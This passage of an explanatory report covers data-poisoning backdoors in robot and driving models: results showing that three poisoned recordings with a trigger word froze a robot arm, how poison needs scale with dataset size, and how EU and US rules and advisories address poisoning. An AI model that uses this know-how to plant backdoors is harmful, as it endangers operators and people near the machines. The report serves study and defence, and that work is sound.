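| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Each figure without the trigger comes from 30 trials, and each figure with it from 90. With three poisoned recordings, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. The strange word confused even the clean model, so a single recording had a smaller effect than comparing 50% with 6.7% suggests. The fair comparison is between 27.8% and 6.7%.

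This attacker only has to contribute recordings and later get the trigger word into an instruction. Huang and colleagues needed much more access to make an arm do a different job, but that is a much more complex behaviour to teach than freezing.

The experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether three poisoned recordings would still be enough in a larger dataset. LeRobot's community collection had about 22,900 recordings. If an attacker has to poison 1% of the data, that would take about 230 recordings, or roughly an hour of material at 15 seconds each. Three would be enough if the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset. Bühler and Schutera leave this question open. They also point out that an attacker can make poisoned recordings by editing existing ones, without owning a robot.

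Hu and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they limit their attacker to a share of the data. In simulated control tasks, they altered the recorded outcomes of some actions so that a robot's model of the world would lead it to plan badly. Altering a small share of the records greatly reduced performance.

Whether adding clean data weakens an attack may depend on whether that data contradicts the poison. No clean recording contains the word "!Imperio", so adding more of them does not train the model to stop responding to it. Extra clean data might weaken an attack on a model's general predictions, however, because clean records of similar movements contain the correct answers.

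If so, a trigger made of ordinary driving should need more poison as the dataset grows. In the American traffic recordings, two cars passed a third together in 0.13% of passing events. A log with 100,000 such events would contain about 130 clean examples of the manoeuvre, and a log with a million about 1,300, all of which the attacker would have to outweigh. Messaoud and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use a car's position alone as the trigger. A small, fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore more likely to be enough when the trigger is a strange word or object than when it is a common manoeuvre, but nobody appears to have tested this by training driving models on datasets of different sizes.

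### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, is the only one of the main binding rules for these machines that explicitly mentions data poisoning. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that such systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work. The protective measures must suit the risks and, where appropriate, address data poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives a similar summary, which is not legally binding.

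The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker better than a robot operator who deliberately records bad demonstrations, because the company has authorised the operator to record. The separate reference to poisoning may still cover the operator, but the wording is open to dispute. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article.

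Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into certain regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

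| System | Main rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety component in the electricity supply | AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in an insulin pump that needs outside certification | AI Act, Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Car | UN Regulation 155 | already in force |
| Ordinary home heating controller | none of these | – |

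A model that only forecasts electricity demand may fall outside Article 15, because the Act covers AI in the electricity supply only where it is a safety component. Cars are also largely outside Article 15, because the Act leaves their detailed requirements to vehicle law.

The deadline for factory robots is less clear. The National Law Review lists machinery among the products with postponed duties, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats it as a special case, so the 2028 date may not apply to these robots.

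The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, though it does not mention data poisoning. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must also stay within its defined task and movement space. This last requirement should rule out a robot that abandons its job to do the attacker's task, but it helps less against one that drops a part during its normal job, because every movement stays within the permitted space.

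UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to test their security measures before a vehicle type is approved. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation was written with hacked vehicles and servers in mind and has no specific rule on training data. A carmaker that identified data poisoning as a risk would have to address it, but some carmakers could overlook the risk.

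None of these three rules specifically requires a test for backdoors. Article 15 comes closest, since its measures against poisoning include detection where appropriate, but it does not specify how to detect a backdoor or how reliable the method must be. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

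A useful legal test would be hard to write, because the tester doesn't know an attacker's trigger. An independent tester could instead plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the company's data and see whether the company finds it. This would test the company's checks, but passing would not prove that the original data were clean.

### Official advice

The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It gives developers and regulators common terms for poisoning and backdoors and describes the limits of known defences, but it includes no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

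The NSA and its partners published *AI Data Security* in May 2025, and CISA and its partners published principles for AI in industrial plants in December 2025. Both documents are also advisory, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring the recommendation to sign its training data. A customer can make the advice binding in a contract, for example by requiring a labelling firm to return signed records with a history of every change.

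MITRE likewise recommends keeping a full history of each dataset. In July 2026 it added advice for red teams, groups that attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It tells them to map the points where an attacker could gain access during training as well as during use. For a robot company, that would mean testing whether a stranger's three bad recordings could get into the next training run.
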